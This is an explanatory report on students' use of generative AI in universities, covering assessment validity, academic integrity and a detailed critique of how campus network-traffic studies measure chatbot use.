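# Generative AI use in higher education: network measurements, academic integrity and university policy

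## Why did generative AI unsettle university assessment?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Most students use it by conversing with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. Since late 2022, chatbots have become an ordinary part of university study. Students ask them to explain a lecture, summarise a reading or check a proof, and some ask them to write their essays. Universities award degrees largely on the basis of work that students do alone and unsupervised, so a tool that can do that work affects what a degree certifies.

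Universities have responded with new rules, more exams and software that tries to detect AI-written text. Researchers have tried to find out how students use AI through surveys, chat logs and records of campus network traffic.

### What a chatbot does with an assignment

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues, and then trained further to follow instructions. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes such models as able to explain concepts, summarise material and answer questions in ordinary language. A student who pastes in an essay question gets a new essay, which the model generates a word or part of a word at a time rather than retrieving an existing one. The student can add the marking criteria, the reading list and a sample of her own writing, ask for 1,500 words at second-year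 standard, and then ask for a less tidy conclusion. With a problem set, she can upload a photograph of the sheet and get back worked solutions. For programming, she can use an AI agent, which can take actions as well as answer questions. It writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.

In early tests, generative AI earned respectable marks, slightly below the student average. In *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, Revell, Yeadon and colleagues gave human markers a mixture of AI-written essays on Old English poetry and essays by first-year Oxford students. The AI essays averaged 60.46 and the students' 63.57, both upper second class marks on the usual British scale. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) used ChatGPT, with the least effort a student could plausibly make, to complete the 115 pieces of work in a semester-long undergraduate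 control systems course. It scored 82.24% against a class average of 84.99%, doing best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects.

AI models' grades on law school exams rose quickly. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that professors at the University of Maryland graded AI answers to their own finals on the same curve as their students. GPT-4-turbo's answers would have earned between B+ and D. Three semesters later, a newer OpenAI model, o3, got three A+s and no grade below B. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that the professors repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better than o3. This result offers limited reassurance, because grades could not rise in subjects where o3 had already earned an A+.

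By late 2026, AI could do most ordinary undergraduate coursework. A committee at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can produce credible solutions to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, mathematics and science problems, proofs and code. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, reports much the same for an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, says that agents could do every assignment in his upper-level Carnegie Mellon course on building software around machine-learning models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts re-graded the models' answers to leading sets of physics test problems and found the scores close to the maximum.

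*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) ran a range of models ten times each on real assignment questions in game theory. The models nearly always answered the easy questions correctly. On the harder ones, stronger models did better than weaker ones but still made mistakes. These mistakes give markers little help in detecting AI use, because students get hard questions wrong too. MIT expects work that students have to do in person, such as laboratory work or a performance, to need the least adjustment.

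### What a mark should show

Inspera's *How do we balance assessment security and flexibility in e-assessment* (2022) follows the education researcher Joughin in defining assessment as observing what students have done and inferring from it what they are capable of. People outside the classroom rely on that inference. An employer who hires an engineering graduate, for example, has never seen the graduate's problem sets and trusts the university to have judged them correctly. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, 2026) describes assessment as the point where learning, credentialing and trust in the institution come together.

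In supervised assessment, such as an invigilated exam or an oral, staff watch the student work, so they know who produced the answer and with what help. In unsupervised assessment, which includes homework, essays, take-home exams and most projects, staff see only the finished product and have to assume that the student produced it. Universities never had proof of this, but doing the work oneself was usually the easiest way to complete it to a decent standard. Copying was easy to catch, capable friends were busy with their own work, and hiring a writer cost money. Some students cheated anyway, but a marker who assumed that students had written their own essays would mostly have been right.

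Universities had good reasons to accept the risk. Nobody can research and write a long essay in a two-hour exam, and some of what universities teach, such as revising an argument or debugging a large program, takes days of repeated attempts. Coursework also lets students consolidate what they know through practice while showing what they have learned, as problem sets, long written assignments, take-home exams and projects have done at MIT for decades. Kästner points out that research on teaching favours frequent, low-stakes assignments with feedback over a few big exams. If a student uses generative AI to do the work, the mark no longer reflects what the student knows, and the student misses the practice.

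### Integrity, misconduct and validity

Academic integrity means honesty in academic work, above all submitting work that counts as one's own under the course rules. Misconduct is a breach of a university's integrity rules, whether or not anyone detects or proves it. Assessment validity is how far a mark reflects what the student knows and can do, so it concerns what the marker can safely conclude rather than how the student behaved.

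Academic misconduct and unreliable marks are separate problems, but people often treat them as one because they mostly occurred together before AI. A student who copied an essay broke the rules and received a mark that didn't reflect her own ability. With AI, one can occur without the other. If a physics course bans all AI and a student uses a chatbot to fix the grammar in a lab report, she has committed misconduct, but her mark is still a good measure of her physics.

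Kästner's course is a real example of the reverse. Students may use AI in any form, without acknowledging it, for everything except written and oral exams. Most assignments used to include a written reflection, and there were quizzes on the reading. One quiz question asked students to name a plausible data problem in a scenario, of a kind described in an assigned paper. A student can now give the question to a chatbot and submit a good answer without opening the paper. She has broken no rule and deceived no one, but Kästner can no longer tell from full marks whether she understood anything. He has replaced the reflections with a 15-minute conversation between each student and a teaching assistant after every assignment. The assistants, whom he encourages to be strict, usually fail quite a few students at the first attempt. He gives no count, and some of those students may just be nervous,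 but the failures suggest that written answers had made some students seem to understand more than they did.

Much recent writing on assessment treats validity as a deeper problem than misconduct, because a university could end AI misconduct by permitting all uses of AI, yet its marks would be no more informative. *When Students Use AI* examines whether scores still support the decisions that universities base on them when students can use AI, legitimately or illegitimately.

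### Copied, bought and generated work

Universities already had procedures for two older ways of submitting work that is not one's own. The first, plagiarism, in its simplest form means copying from a source without saying so. It costs nothing and takes minutes, but the source still exists, so software can match the passage to a website, a journal article or another student's essay, and a tutor can show a panel the two texts side by side. The student may dispute intent but can hardly deny that the texts overlap.

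Paid ghostwriting, which universities also call contract cheating, evades matching software because the text is new. But the student has to find a writer, pay for each piece of work, wait hours or days, and trust a stranger not to reveal the cheating. Ghostwriting also leaves a record of payments and messages, and sometimes the student's prose style changes abruptly from one essay to the next. Some countries have targeted the sellers, including Australia, which banned commercial cheating services in 2020.

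Generated text is as new as a ghostwritten essay and as cheap and quick to get as a copied one. Igor Chirikov, who studies students' use of AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Kapoor in a 2026 interview that a student can produce in under half an hour what would once have taken all night. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) describes a service that logs in to a student's course site, finds the assignments and completes them. It costs $11.99 a month for one or two subjects. In the company's own demonstration, the service completed and submitted a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds and scored eight out of eight. The demonstration is an advertisement rather than a trial, but it is consistent with what universities have found. Queen's University in Canada now treats delegating a whole assignment to AI as ghostwriting, even in courses that permit AI.

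A tutor who suspects that a student used AI has no accomplice to question and no original to find, because the model generates the text for that one request and would word it differently if the request were repeated. Chirikov notes that even a tutor who has correctly spotted AI-written work may spend a long time trying to prove it, whereas evidence of plagiarism is easier to collect. AI detection software only estimates whether a text came from AI, so its result is weaker evidence for a panel than a matching source.

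### Augmentation and automation

"Using AI" covers very different kinds of behaviour. Suppose a first-year economics course sets a 1,500-word essay on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, drawing on four assigned papers.

Students can use AI to do their work for them (automation) or to help them do it themselves (augmentation). In the first case, a student pastes the question and the papers into a chatbot, asks for an essay with references, changes a few phrases and submits it. In the second, a student reads the papers and gets stuck on why two of them reach opposite conclusions from similar data. She asks the chatbot to explain the statistical method, writes a draft, and then asks for the strongest objection to it. She can't defend her second section against it, so she rewrites that section. The two essays might well get the same mark, and both students would truthfully answer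 "yes" if a survey asked whether they had used AI for the assignment.

MIT's committee made "augmentation not automation" one of its guiding principles. Students had told it that they were most tempted to hand over their thinking when they feared missing a deadline, so the same student may use AI to augment her work one day and automate it another. Many uses also fall between the two. A student who asks for an outline and then writes every sentence herself has automated the planning, which matters a great deal if the assignment was meant to teach planning. She may not notice that she has done this. Ellis and Dégallier Rochat (2026) observe in *Is your university's responsible AI policy undermining your students' learning?* that prompting, reading and re-prompting feels productive, but students learn from effort only when they work through the steps towards the answer. They add that beginners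 often cannot tell which kind of effort they are making.

Neither word determines what a student may do. Both economics students would be guilty of misconduct under a total ban, and neither would be under Kästner's rules.

### From a separate website to a built-in feature

Generative AI was good enough to worry about before most people had heard of it. Around 2021, a colleague suggested that Kästner try GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on his reading quizzes. Its answers met his marking criteria even without access to the assigned paper. He changed nothing at the time, and few students would have known where to find it.

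OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users by the end of January 2023, according to Schroeder's *Setting a Context for Agentic AI in Higher Ed*. Some universities responded with early bans. At that stage it was at least clear what a ban covered, because using AI meant going to a particular website and typing a request.

Generative AI was soon built into ordinary search and writing software. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and that November it began selling businesses an assistant that drafts and rewrites text inside Word. Google started placing AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024. A student who looks up a date may now read AI output without asking for it, and Chirikov describes a student who opens a grammar checker as a click away from having the whole piece rewritten.

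During 2025, AI tools began to act on their own. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, describes web browsers that a student can tell to log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, and complete everything due that day. Perplexity gave students its version for free. By November, CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) had set out a coordinated response for colleges and acknowledged that no single technical fix existed. Early in 2026, an entrepreneur launched an agent built for Canvas, and UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) relayed a report that such agents could complete entire online courses. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* tells its teaching staff that course platforms currently cannot detect this activity.

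To decide how to respond to generative AI, a university needs to know how much its students use it and for what, whether its rules change that use, and whether students still learn what the course sets out to teach. Use is harder to establish now that AI is built into search engines and word processors. The effect of the rules matters because a ban that only honest students obey puts them at a disadvantage. Marks for unsupervised work used to be enough to show whether students had learned the material, but they no longer are on their own.

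## What can a university network reveal about AI use?

A university runs the network that its students use on campus, so it can count their connections to chatbots without surveying them. In *Network Traffic as a Scalable Ethnographic Lens*, Hu, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) argue that surveys can miss AI use because students forget brief uses and have reasons to hide others, so they recorded the network traffic of student volunteers at New York University. Traffic records have a different weakness, because they contain only metadata, such as a connection's time, destination and volume, and not its content.

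### One request, step by step

Suppose a student connects her laptop to the campus Wi-Fi, usually by signing in with her university account, and asks ChatGPT to explain a statistical method. The network gives her laptop an IP address, a number that identifies the device. The university can normally match that address to her account for as long as it keeps the sign-in records.

To find ChatGPT's server, her browser then sends a domain-name lookup, a query for the numerical address of chatgpt.com. The query usually goes to a university-run server, which can log the name, the time and the laptop's address. Some browsers encrypt their lookups and send them to an outside company, so the university doesn't see the name.

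Next, the browser opens an encrypted connection. One server may host many websites, so the opening message includes the name of the requested site, in a field called Server Name Indication. This field is normally sent unencrypted, even under TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves exposed.

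Encryption hides everything after that, including the prompt, the answer and the address of the particular page. The operator still sees the size, direction and timing of each packet of data. Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, worked out what a simple exchange looks like by recording unencrypted traffic to a model on their own server. The user's computer connects to the server and sends the prompt, almost no data moves while the model processes it, and then the server sends the response. They found the same pattern in encrypted traffic to commercial models. An operator who examines the packets closely enough can therefore tell that the student asked something and got a reply. The university could read the words only if it had set up the laptop to allow decryption, which it can do on computers it manages but not normally on a student's own.

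Even page addresses would reveal much more about AI use than server names alone. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records that the measurement company Comscore collects from a panel of households, including the path of each page. Opening a saved ChatGPT conversation requests a path that contains the conversation's identifier. Of 9,481 households that visited ChatGPT over ten months, 5,265 loaded a conversation while logged in. The others may have chatted without an account or only viewed the front page. A campus log of server names would show all of these households the same way, as contacting chatgpt.com.

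### Three ways to collect the records

Passive logging takes place at the campus edge, where the university's network meets the internet. Software there inspects traffic and writes a record for each flow, which is a single connection between a device and a service. In *Campus Traffic and e-Learning during COVID-19 Pandemic*, Favale, Soro and colleagues (2020) used an existing system of this kind to study the first lockdown at Politecnico di Torino, an Italian technical university with about 35,000 students. The system logged addresses and technical measures such as delay, disguised the addresses of users' devices and stored no content. To study AI use, researchers match the server names in such logs to a list of AI services, as a team at UNSW Sydney did on its campus. Edge logging has the advantage of covering everyone on the campus network, including people who would never volunteer for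 a study.

Domain-lookup logs are simpler. Each entry gives a domain name, a time and a device's address, but no volume or duration. Devices store the answer to a lookup for a while, so a student who asks a chatbot ten questions in a row may trigger only one lookup. Some browsers look up the links on a page before anyone clicks on them, so a lookup doesn't prove that anyone visited the site. At best, these logs show roughly how many devices tried to reach a chatbot on a given day.

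A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a device's traffic through a chosen server, so a research VPN can capture use at home and on mobile data, which edge logging misses. Hu and colleagues asked students to install a standard VPN app and scan a code that connected it to the research team's server. For three weeks, the server recorded the names of the sites each device contacted, with times and data volumes, under identifiers that the students generated themselves.

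But this method covers only volunteers, in this case from one graduate engineering course, who knew about the recording. Of the 18 students whom Hu and colleagues interviewed afterwards, ten said they had changed their online behaviour, especially in the first days. One began browsing in incognito mode, and another said he would switch the VPN off before visiting a pornographic site, which a student could also do before breaking a course rule.

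### Recognising a chatbot

These measurements depend on distinguishing chatbot traffic from other traffic. In *From Prompts to Packets*, Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025) tested how much the server name helps with this. Students and researchers used the Android apps of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for 20 hours each, requesting text for half the time and images for the other half. The team then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to identify the app from the first 512 bytes of data in each flow.

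The classifier's F1 score combines precision and recall. For Copilot, precision is the share of flows labelled as Copilot that really are Copilot, and recall is the share of real Copilot flows that the classifier finds. F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a low value for either lowers the score. With 90% precision and 50% recall, for example, F1 is 64%.

The classifier scored 91.7% with the server names visible and 71.4% when the team overwrote them with zeros. Nearly all of the drop came from Copilot, whose recall fell from 97% to 52%, while recall for ChatGPT and Gemini stayed at about 89%. The team removed the names only for testing, after the classifier had learned to rely on them, so one trained without names might do better. The test was also much easier than the real task, because the classifier only had to tell three chatbots apart, while on a campus it would have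 to pick them out from video, games, email and thousands of other services.

Server names are also an imperfect guide. In the text sessions with Copilot, only 14% of flows went to copilot.microsoft.com. Others went to servers for usage statistics or for signing in to Microsoft accounts. Counting only copilot.microsoft.com therefore misses most of the app's connections, but counting every Microsoft name on the list would also include people who are logging in to their email.

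Server names may also become harder to see. The standard that Rescorla and colleagues published in March 2026 lets a browser encrypt the server name, so that an observer learns which hosting company the browser is contacting but not which of its sites. They add that an observer may still be able to identify the site from an unencrypted domain-name lookup or from the server's address. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned more than 13 million domains and found 1.1 million that used the new method. Cloudflare controlled 99.99% of these. About one in five Firefox browsers attempted such a connection each day. Most names are still visible, but a decision by one or two companies could suddenly remove a popular chatbot from a university's logs. The encryption would also weaken the filters that universities use to block sites. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling and colleagues,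 2026) treats education networks as one of the main cases to plan for.

### Why flows and bytes don't count questions

The number of flows in a chatbot session need not match the number of questions asked. In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Peeling Back the Layers*, Kitsul (2026) compared what a browser does during a ChatGPT session with what a network operator sees. In a single turn (one message and its reply), the browser prepares the request, receives the answer as a stream, checks its status and then prepares speculatively for another request. The session also produces a good deal of other traffic from loading the page, telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is running) and checks that the user is not a bot.

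All the answers in a session travel over one connection that stays open, so a conversation of ten questions can appear in a flow log as one long flow that carries the answers and other flows that carry none. Kitsul could identify individual turns in the encrypted traffic from the direction, timing and bunching of packets. That method requires a record of each packet, whereas an ordinary flow log has only one record per connection.

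The number of connections also depends on how a person reaches the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that a prompt sent through an API, the interface that lets programs use a model directly, used a single connection, while the same prompt in a browser opened several at once. With AI agents, even the number of prompts no longer reflects human activity. In one of their recordings, a coding agent sent 24 prompts over 15 minutes after a single request from a person.

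Data volume is an even worse measure of AI use. Montieri and colleagues recorded ten hours of text use for each chatbot, which produced 1,573 megabytes for ChatGPT, 67 for Gemini and 55 for Copilot. ChatGPT transferred more than twice as much data for text as for images, which the team attributes to its sending long answers in many small pieces. The users chose their own prompts, so they may have asked ChatGPT for longer answers, but that could hardly explain a more than twentyfold difference.

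Estimates of chatbot use based on traffic volume can be far off. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (Koneva, García Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7,593 bytes for a question and its answer, measured by sending school mathematics questions to seven models through APIs. At that rate, the ChatGPT recordings would contain roughly 345 exchanges a minute, far more than anyone could type, and the Copilot recordings about 12. When Montieri and colleagues gave all three apps identical prompts in a separate test, Gemini produced the highest peaks in traffic and ChatGPT looked much like Copilot. A university that ranks chatbots by volume is partly ranking how their apps deliver text, so an app update could change the ranking even if students' use stayed the same.

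### From flows to sessions to people

Researchers usually reduce the clutter by grouping flows into sessions. A session is a run of activity with one tool that ends after a period of inactivity, whose length the researcher has to choose. Suppose a log shows one student's laptop contacting a chatbot at 14:00, 14:02, 14:06 and 14:14, with gaps of two, four and eight minutes.

| Inactivity limit | Sessions | Number of sessions | Total length |
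|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 14:00–14:02, 14:06, 14:14 | 3 | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 14:00–14:06, 14:14 | 2 | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 14:00–14:14 | 1 | 14 minutes |

The same four contacts can thus count as three brief sessions or as one session seven times as long as the three combined. No limit is right in every case, because the student could have spent the eight minutes reading a long reply or getting coffee. A finding that students use AI in short bursts depends heavily on the limit chosen, so a careful study tries several. Hu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of theirs. They describe their method as using a five-minute limit, with similar results at three and ten minutes, but their discussion of limitations gives a ten-minute limit and mentions no such check.

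Counting people requires another assumption. Favale and colleagues counted the daily users of a remote-desktop service by IP address, assuming that each address belonged to one person for the day. This assumption is reasonable for a staff member's home connection but less so for students who carry a laptop and a phone. Hu and colleagues recorded 203 devices from roughly 120 participants, so treating each device as a student would overstate the number of students by about 70%.

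The measured share of students who use AI can be too low for the same reason. Suppose 100 students each have a laptop and a phone, and all of them use ChatGPT, but only on their laptops. Half of their devices contact ChatGPT, although every student uses it. Shared computers cause the opposite error, since 30 students may use one library machine in a week and appear as a single device. A university could fix much of this by linking devices to student accounts, but it would give up the anonymity that makes the research acceptable to many people.

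### What the logs miss

A log kept at the edge of a university's network records only the traffic that passes through that point. During the 2020 lockdown, incoming traffic at Politecnico di Torino fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, yet around 16,000 students a day were attending its online classes. Favale and colleagues could see those classes because the university hosted them on its own servers, but they could not have seen what else the students had open at home. Logs also miss activity in a normal term, because students write many of their essays off campus and can switch their phones to mobile data in the library. A commercial VPN hides the sites a student visits from the university, and a model that runs on the student's own laptop need not use the network at all.

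AI built into other products poses a different problem, because its traffic is logged but nobody can tell it apart from the product's other traffic. Google shows AI-written summaries in its search results, so Hu and colleagues at first counted connections to google.com as use of Gemini. On one device, this gave a count of 80,531 for Gemini and 15,371 for ChatGPT. They then left Gemini out of their totals, which was the better choice but also excluded students who had deliberately opened Gemini. Office software raises the same problem, since a request to an assistant inside a word processor may go to the same company's servers as the document.

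Some connections happen automatically. In the ChatGPT text sessions that Montieri and colleagues recorded, 11% of flows went to an outside service that collects performance data. A background app or open browser tab can also contact its servers when nobody is using it. Researchers can exclude very small or isolated flows, but a user's quick question may produce similar traffic.

Even an exact count of the questions students send to chatbots would not show why they asked them. A student may use a chatbot for coursework, a job application, a recipe or a dispute with a landlord. A rise in activity before exams suggests that much of the student body's use is for study, but it doesn't show the purpose of any single connection.

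### Why a log cannot show misconduct

Whether a student has broken a rule depends on what her course allows, what she asked the chatbot for and what she handed in. The network log records none of these. Of the two economics students in the previous section, one had a chatbot write her essay and the other used it to test her own argument. Both would show up in the log as an evening of traffic to the same server, and the student who did her own work might well have the longer session. An empty log doesn't prove that a student followed the rules either, because she can easily use another connection.

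Network logs come closest to evidence of cheating in a supervised exam that bans all internet use. A burst of chatbot traffic from a candidate's laptop would be a good reason to investigate, but the university would still have to rule out a background connection and confirm who had the laptop.

### Privacy, consent and ethics review

A university that promises to store "only metadata" still holds sensitive records, because metadata can be revealing without any content. Hu and colleagues point out that the hours when a student's devices are inactive suggest when she sleeps. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size and timing of packets can also reveal some information about the contents of encrypted traffic.

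In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers any information that someone could link to an identifiable person, which normally includes a log that the university can match to student accounts. The university needs a lawful basis for collecting such data, has to tell people what it is for, and should keep no more than that purpose requires. It can't simply reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, so a log kept for network security is not automatically available for disciplinary cases. The rules are looser for scientific research, provided that there are safeguards.

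Researchers must also meet ethical requirements, and what is practical depends on the method. Montieri and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by using test phones, accounts created for the study and people who had agreed to take part. An institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people at American universities, approved the VPN study. Students read a plain-language account of the risks, signed a consent form and could withdraw at any time. They received full course credit only if they kept the VPN on for long enough, which conflicts slightly with their freedom to switch it off. Twelve of the 18 people Hu and colleagues interviewed had felt uneasy about the monitoring at first, and several said they accepted it because a university was running it for research.

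A university can't realistically get signed consent from everyone whose traffic enters or leaves the campus network, so it has to protect them by limiting what it records and who can see it. At Politecnico di Torino, university officers approved and supervised the collection, and the system disguised device addresses. Such safeguards also make the data useless for discipline, because nobody can trace traffic back to a student without undoing them. Students who accepted monitoring on those terms would have good reason to object if the university later undid the safeguards.

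## What have measurements of campus traffic found?

Researchers have published very few measurements of AI use on university networks. The earliest comes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, where Lyu, Wang and Sivaraman presented *Measuring GenAI Usage Patterns in a University Campus via Network Traffic Analysis* in August 2024. Montieri and colleagues reviewed the field a year later and knew of no other study of how generative AI apps behave on a network.

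The UNSW team used packet captures, which record every packet, to match server names to AI services and compare changes in traffic with events on campus. According to APNIC's *Highlights of AINTEC 2024* (2024), a conference report on the Asia-Pacific internet registry's blog, they also modelled the sizes of questions and answers and the course of individual users' sessions. Encryption hid the content, but the team could identify image generation because the replies were much larger. They observed more use near exam periods. APNIC gives no figure for the increase and offers only possible reasons, such as revision or help with code.

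The study had an advantage over later ones because Google had only just begun to put AI summaries above its search results when it was published, so a connection to an AI company's server was still a fairly good sign that somebody had opened a chatbot.

### Nearly nine devices in ten, if Google counts

The most detailed figures come from Hu and colleagues, who used a research VPN to log traffic from New York University students' devices for three weeks. They recorded 27.2 million flows from 203 devices to more than 776,000 domains. AI services accounted for 1.32 million of these flows (4.9%), and 180 devices (88.7%) contacted at least one of them.

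Both percentages are hard to interpret because of the google.com connections counted as Gemini. The team left these connections out of their usage totals, but they name Gemini among the services that make up the 4.9%. This makes a large difference, since the 15 heavily used devices in their table made 587,720 contacts classed as Gemini and 40,153 with ChatGPT, a ratio of nearly 15 to one.

If the table counts flows in the same way as the overall total, the Gemini contacts of these 15 devices make up about 45% of all AI flows in the study. Removing them would cut the AI share from 4.9% to 2.7%. The other 188 devices must have visited Google too, and if they had the same mix of services as the 15, removing their Gemini contacts as well would cut the share to about 0.4%.

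It is probably higher than that, because the 15 are an odd selection. The team describes them as the devices with the broadest use of AI services, but the table ranks them by total contacts, including those with Gemini, so it is in effect a list of the heaviest Google users. One of the 15 never contacted ChatGPT.

Even a corrected share would be a poor measure of how much students rely on AI. Hu and colleagues treat a flow as typically one request and its reply, but an entire ChatGPT conversation can travel over one connection, while loading a single news site can open dozens. If a student used ChatGPT all evening and briefly checked the news, most of the logged flows could easily come from the news site.

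The 88.7% figure would be more useful if it were clear whether google.com counted towards it. If it did, almost any device in normal use would qualify, and the 23 that didn't were probably rarely connected. If google.com was excluded, at least four in five of the roughly 120 students had a device that contacted a dedicated AI service during the three weeks, because the 23 remaining devices could belong to at most 23 students.

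That result would still cover only volunteers from one course. Their average age was 24. Most were studying computer engineering and the course was in cybersecurity, so they probably knew more than most students about what a VPN can record. Each could enrol at most two devices and could switch the VPN off at any time. Nobody can estimate from this group what share of history undergraduates, or even of New York University students, use a chatbot.

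### Seven hours a day

Hu and colleagues report that average daily AI use rose from about one hour to more than seven in the last week of term (9 to 14 May). The table of 15 devices suggests a more ordinary explanation than the average student using AI for seven hours a day.

For each device, the table gives the number of contacts with AI services other than Gemini and a total usage time. In all 15 rows, the time equals the number of contacts multiplied by ten seconds, with any leftover minutes dropped. Four rows serve as examples.

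| Contacts classed as Gemini | Contacts with other AI services | Usage time in the table | Other contacts × 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,531 | 15,383 | 1 day 18 hours | 42.7 hours |
| 38,036 | 4,687 | 13 hours | 13.0 hours |
| 48,154 | 595 | 1 hour | 1.7 hours |
| 24,129 | 437 | 1 hour | 1.2 hours |

The system most likely logged traffic in ten-second blocks and counted any block containing AI traffic as ten seconds of use. Hours measured this way can include idle connections and telemetry, so a student who leaves the page open during lunch may add to her total. The method can also undercount use, since five minutes spent reading a long answer may add almost nothing.

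Google traffic probably inflates the connection times more than idle tabs do. Hu and colleagues mention a device with over 80,000 requests and more than 11 days of connection time, which must be the one in the first row. Counting ten seconds for each of its 95,914 contacts, including those with Gemini, gives 11.1 days. That is more than 12 hours a day for three weeks, and no student uses AI that much. Without Gemini, the device's total is the 1 day and 18 hours shown in the table.

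The seven-hour peak probably includes Google as well. Without Gemini, the 15 devices averaged about nine hours each over the entire study, and eight of them logged less than seven. With Gemini, they averaged more than five and a half hours a day over the three weeks, which makes a peak above seven quite possible. The daily average also covers only the devices active that day, so students who did not use AI that day did not lower it.

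Course credit may have pushed the figure up further, because it depended on time connected and some students left their devices running longer than usual to increase their total. One checked about every two hours that his total was still rising. Students short of the minimum had the most reason to leave their devices running towards the end of the study, which for many participants would have been close to exams.

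Even so, some of the increase is probably real. Idle tabs and Google searches also inflated the figures on ordinary days, so they can't easily explain a sevenfold rise on their own. But students preparing for exams and finishing projects spend more time at their computers, and that alone would produce more searches and open tabs. A better test would be whether AI's share of all traffic, excluding google.com, rose that week. The number of devices using AI each day also rose, but the number of devices observed was changing too, because limited server capacity led the team to enroll students in groups.

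Hu and colleagues emphasise that few participants reported using AI more at the end of term. They take this as a sign that students fail to notice, remember or admit changes in their own behaviour. That may well be true, but the evidence is thin. The team interviewed only 18 people and mostly asked whether they had turned off the VPN, how it fitted into their day and whether they trusted it. People who aren't asked about their revision habits have little reason to mention them.

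The finding that students use AI in short bursts needs similar caution. Most sessions lasted less than ten minutes, and the pattern was the same for every tool, including Gemini. The sessions recorded as Gemini were largely Google searches, so short sessions may be typical of web use in general, at least when researchers count a session as over after five minutes of inactivity.

### What university IT offices can count

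A university that buys a ChatGPT licence gets a better measure of use than hours of traffic, because the software counts people and messages directly. Chico State's *ChatGPT Edu Frequently Asked Questions* says that administrators can see how many users are active each day and how many messages are sent to each model, but that they review individual prompts only in rare cases. These counts include use at home and on mobile data, which a campus log would miss.

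Journalists have started to collect usage figures from universities. UConn's *FOI #25-442* (2025), published by the university, is a public-records request from October 2025 in which a Bloomberg reporter asked for monthly totals of active users and messages. Asianet Newsable (2025) reports figures that Bloomberg obtained for 20 campuses, where people used ChatGPT more than 14 million times in September 2025, an average of 176 interactions per user, or about six a day. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 80,000 users, or about 4,000 per campus. Calculating an adoption rate would also require the number of students and staff at each university.

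About 25,000 of the University of South Carolina's 40,000 students and more than 8,000 staff have signed up for a university ChatGPT account, according to States Newsroom's *USC among top college users of ChatGPT, renews OpenAI contract for $2.5M* (2026). In the 2025–26 academic year they used 30 million credits, which OpenAI uses to charge for advanced features, compared with the one million included in the contract.

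The university's head of information technology, Brice Bible, said that most use consisted of basic prompts. Between 3,000 and 5,000 people, about three-fifths of them students, had used "deep research", a function for long, multi-step tasks. If those figures are right, at most about 3,000 students, or 7.5% of the student body, account for all the heavy use by students. An average such as 176 interactions per user could result from a similar imbalance, with a small group sending thousands of messages and most people sending a few dozen.

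A count of accounts can overstate or understate use. Some of the 25,000 may have signed up and never come back, while students who use a personal ChatGPT account, or Claude or Gemini, aren't counted. A student who plans to break a course rule has a reason to use an account that the university doesn't administer. South Carolina's future totals will also be harder to compare with this one, because since autumn 2026 each student gets 60 credits a month by default, enough for one deep-research prompt and two images.

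### Exams and term time

An outage at Tulane University in New Orleans, apparently in spring 2023, was an early sign that students turn to chatbots around exams. Moran's *Final exam crunch crashes ChatGPT*, published in the student newspaper, reported that ChatGPT had stopped working on the campus Wi-Fi as finals approached. The university said it had not blocked the site. Its vice president for information technology, Noel Wong, said ChatGPT was throttling, or deliberately limiting, traffic from Tulane because of the number of requests.

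Wong said that ChatGPT applied its limits by network. Students on campus Wi-Fi typically reach the internet through a small number of shared addresses, so a few thousand of them can look like one very heavy user to an outside website. The outage therefore doesn't mean that AI traffic had overwhelmed Tulane's own network. It also doesn't measure demand, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many requests triggered the limit, and some students could still connect.

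One student, Johnny Kirven, was using ChatGPT to write mock questions for an organisational behaviour exam. When it failed, he switched his phone to mobile data and carried on. In Tulane's logs, he would have appeared to stop using ChatGPT, on a day when demand was unusually high. Heavy AI traffic before exams also does not necessarily mean heavy cheating, since writing practice questions, as Kirven did, is an ordinary way to revise.

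AI use was heavier around exams at UNSW, New York University and Tulane. The evidence came from packet captures at UNSW, a VPN at New York University and a service failure at Tulane. The agreement between such different kinds of evidence is a good reason to believe the pattern is real, but none of them provides a trustworthy estimate of its size.

Campus logs can't show whether students use less AI in the holidays, because students who go home are no longer on the campus network. Some journalists have looked for a term-time pattern in other data. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Traffic Rebounds With Start of School Year* cites an estimate by the analytics company SimilarWeb that visits to ChatGPT rose by about 12% in one week in September 2023. The rise could reflect the start of term or adults returning from their summer holidays.

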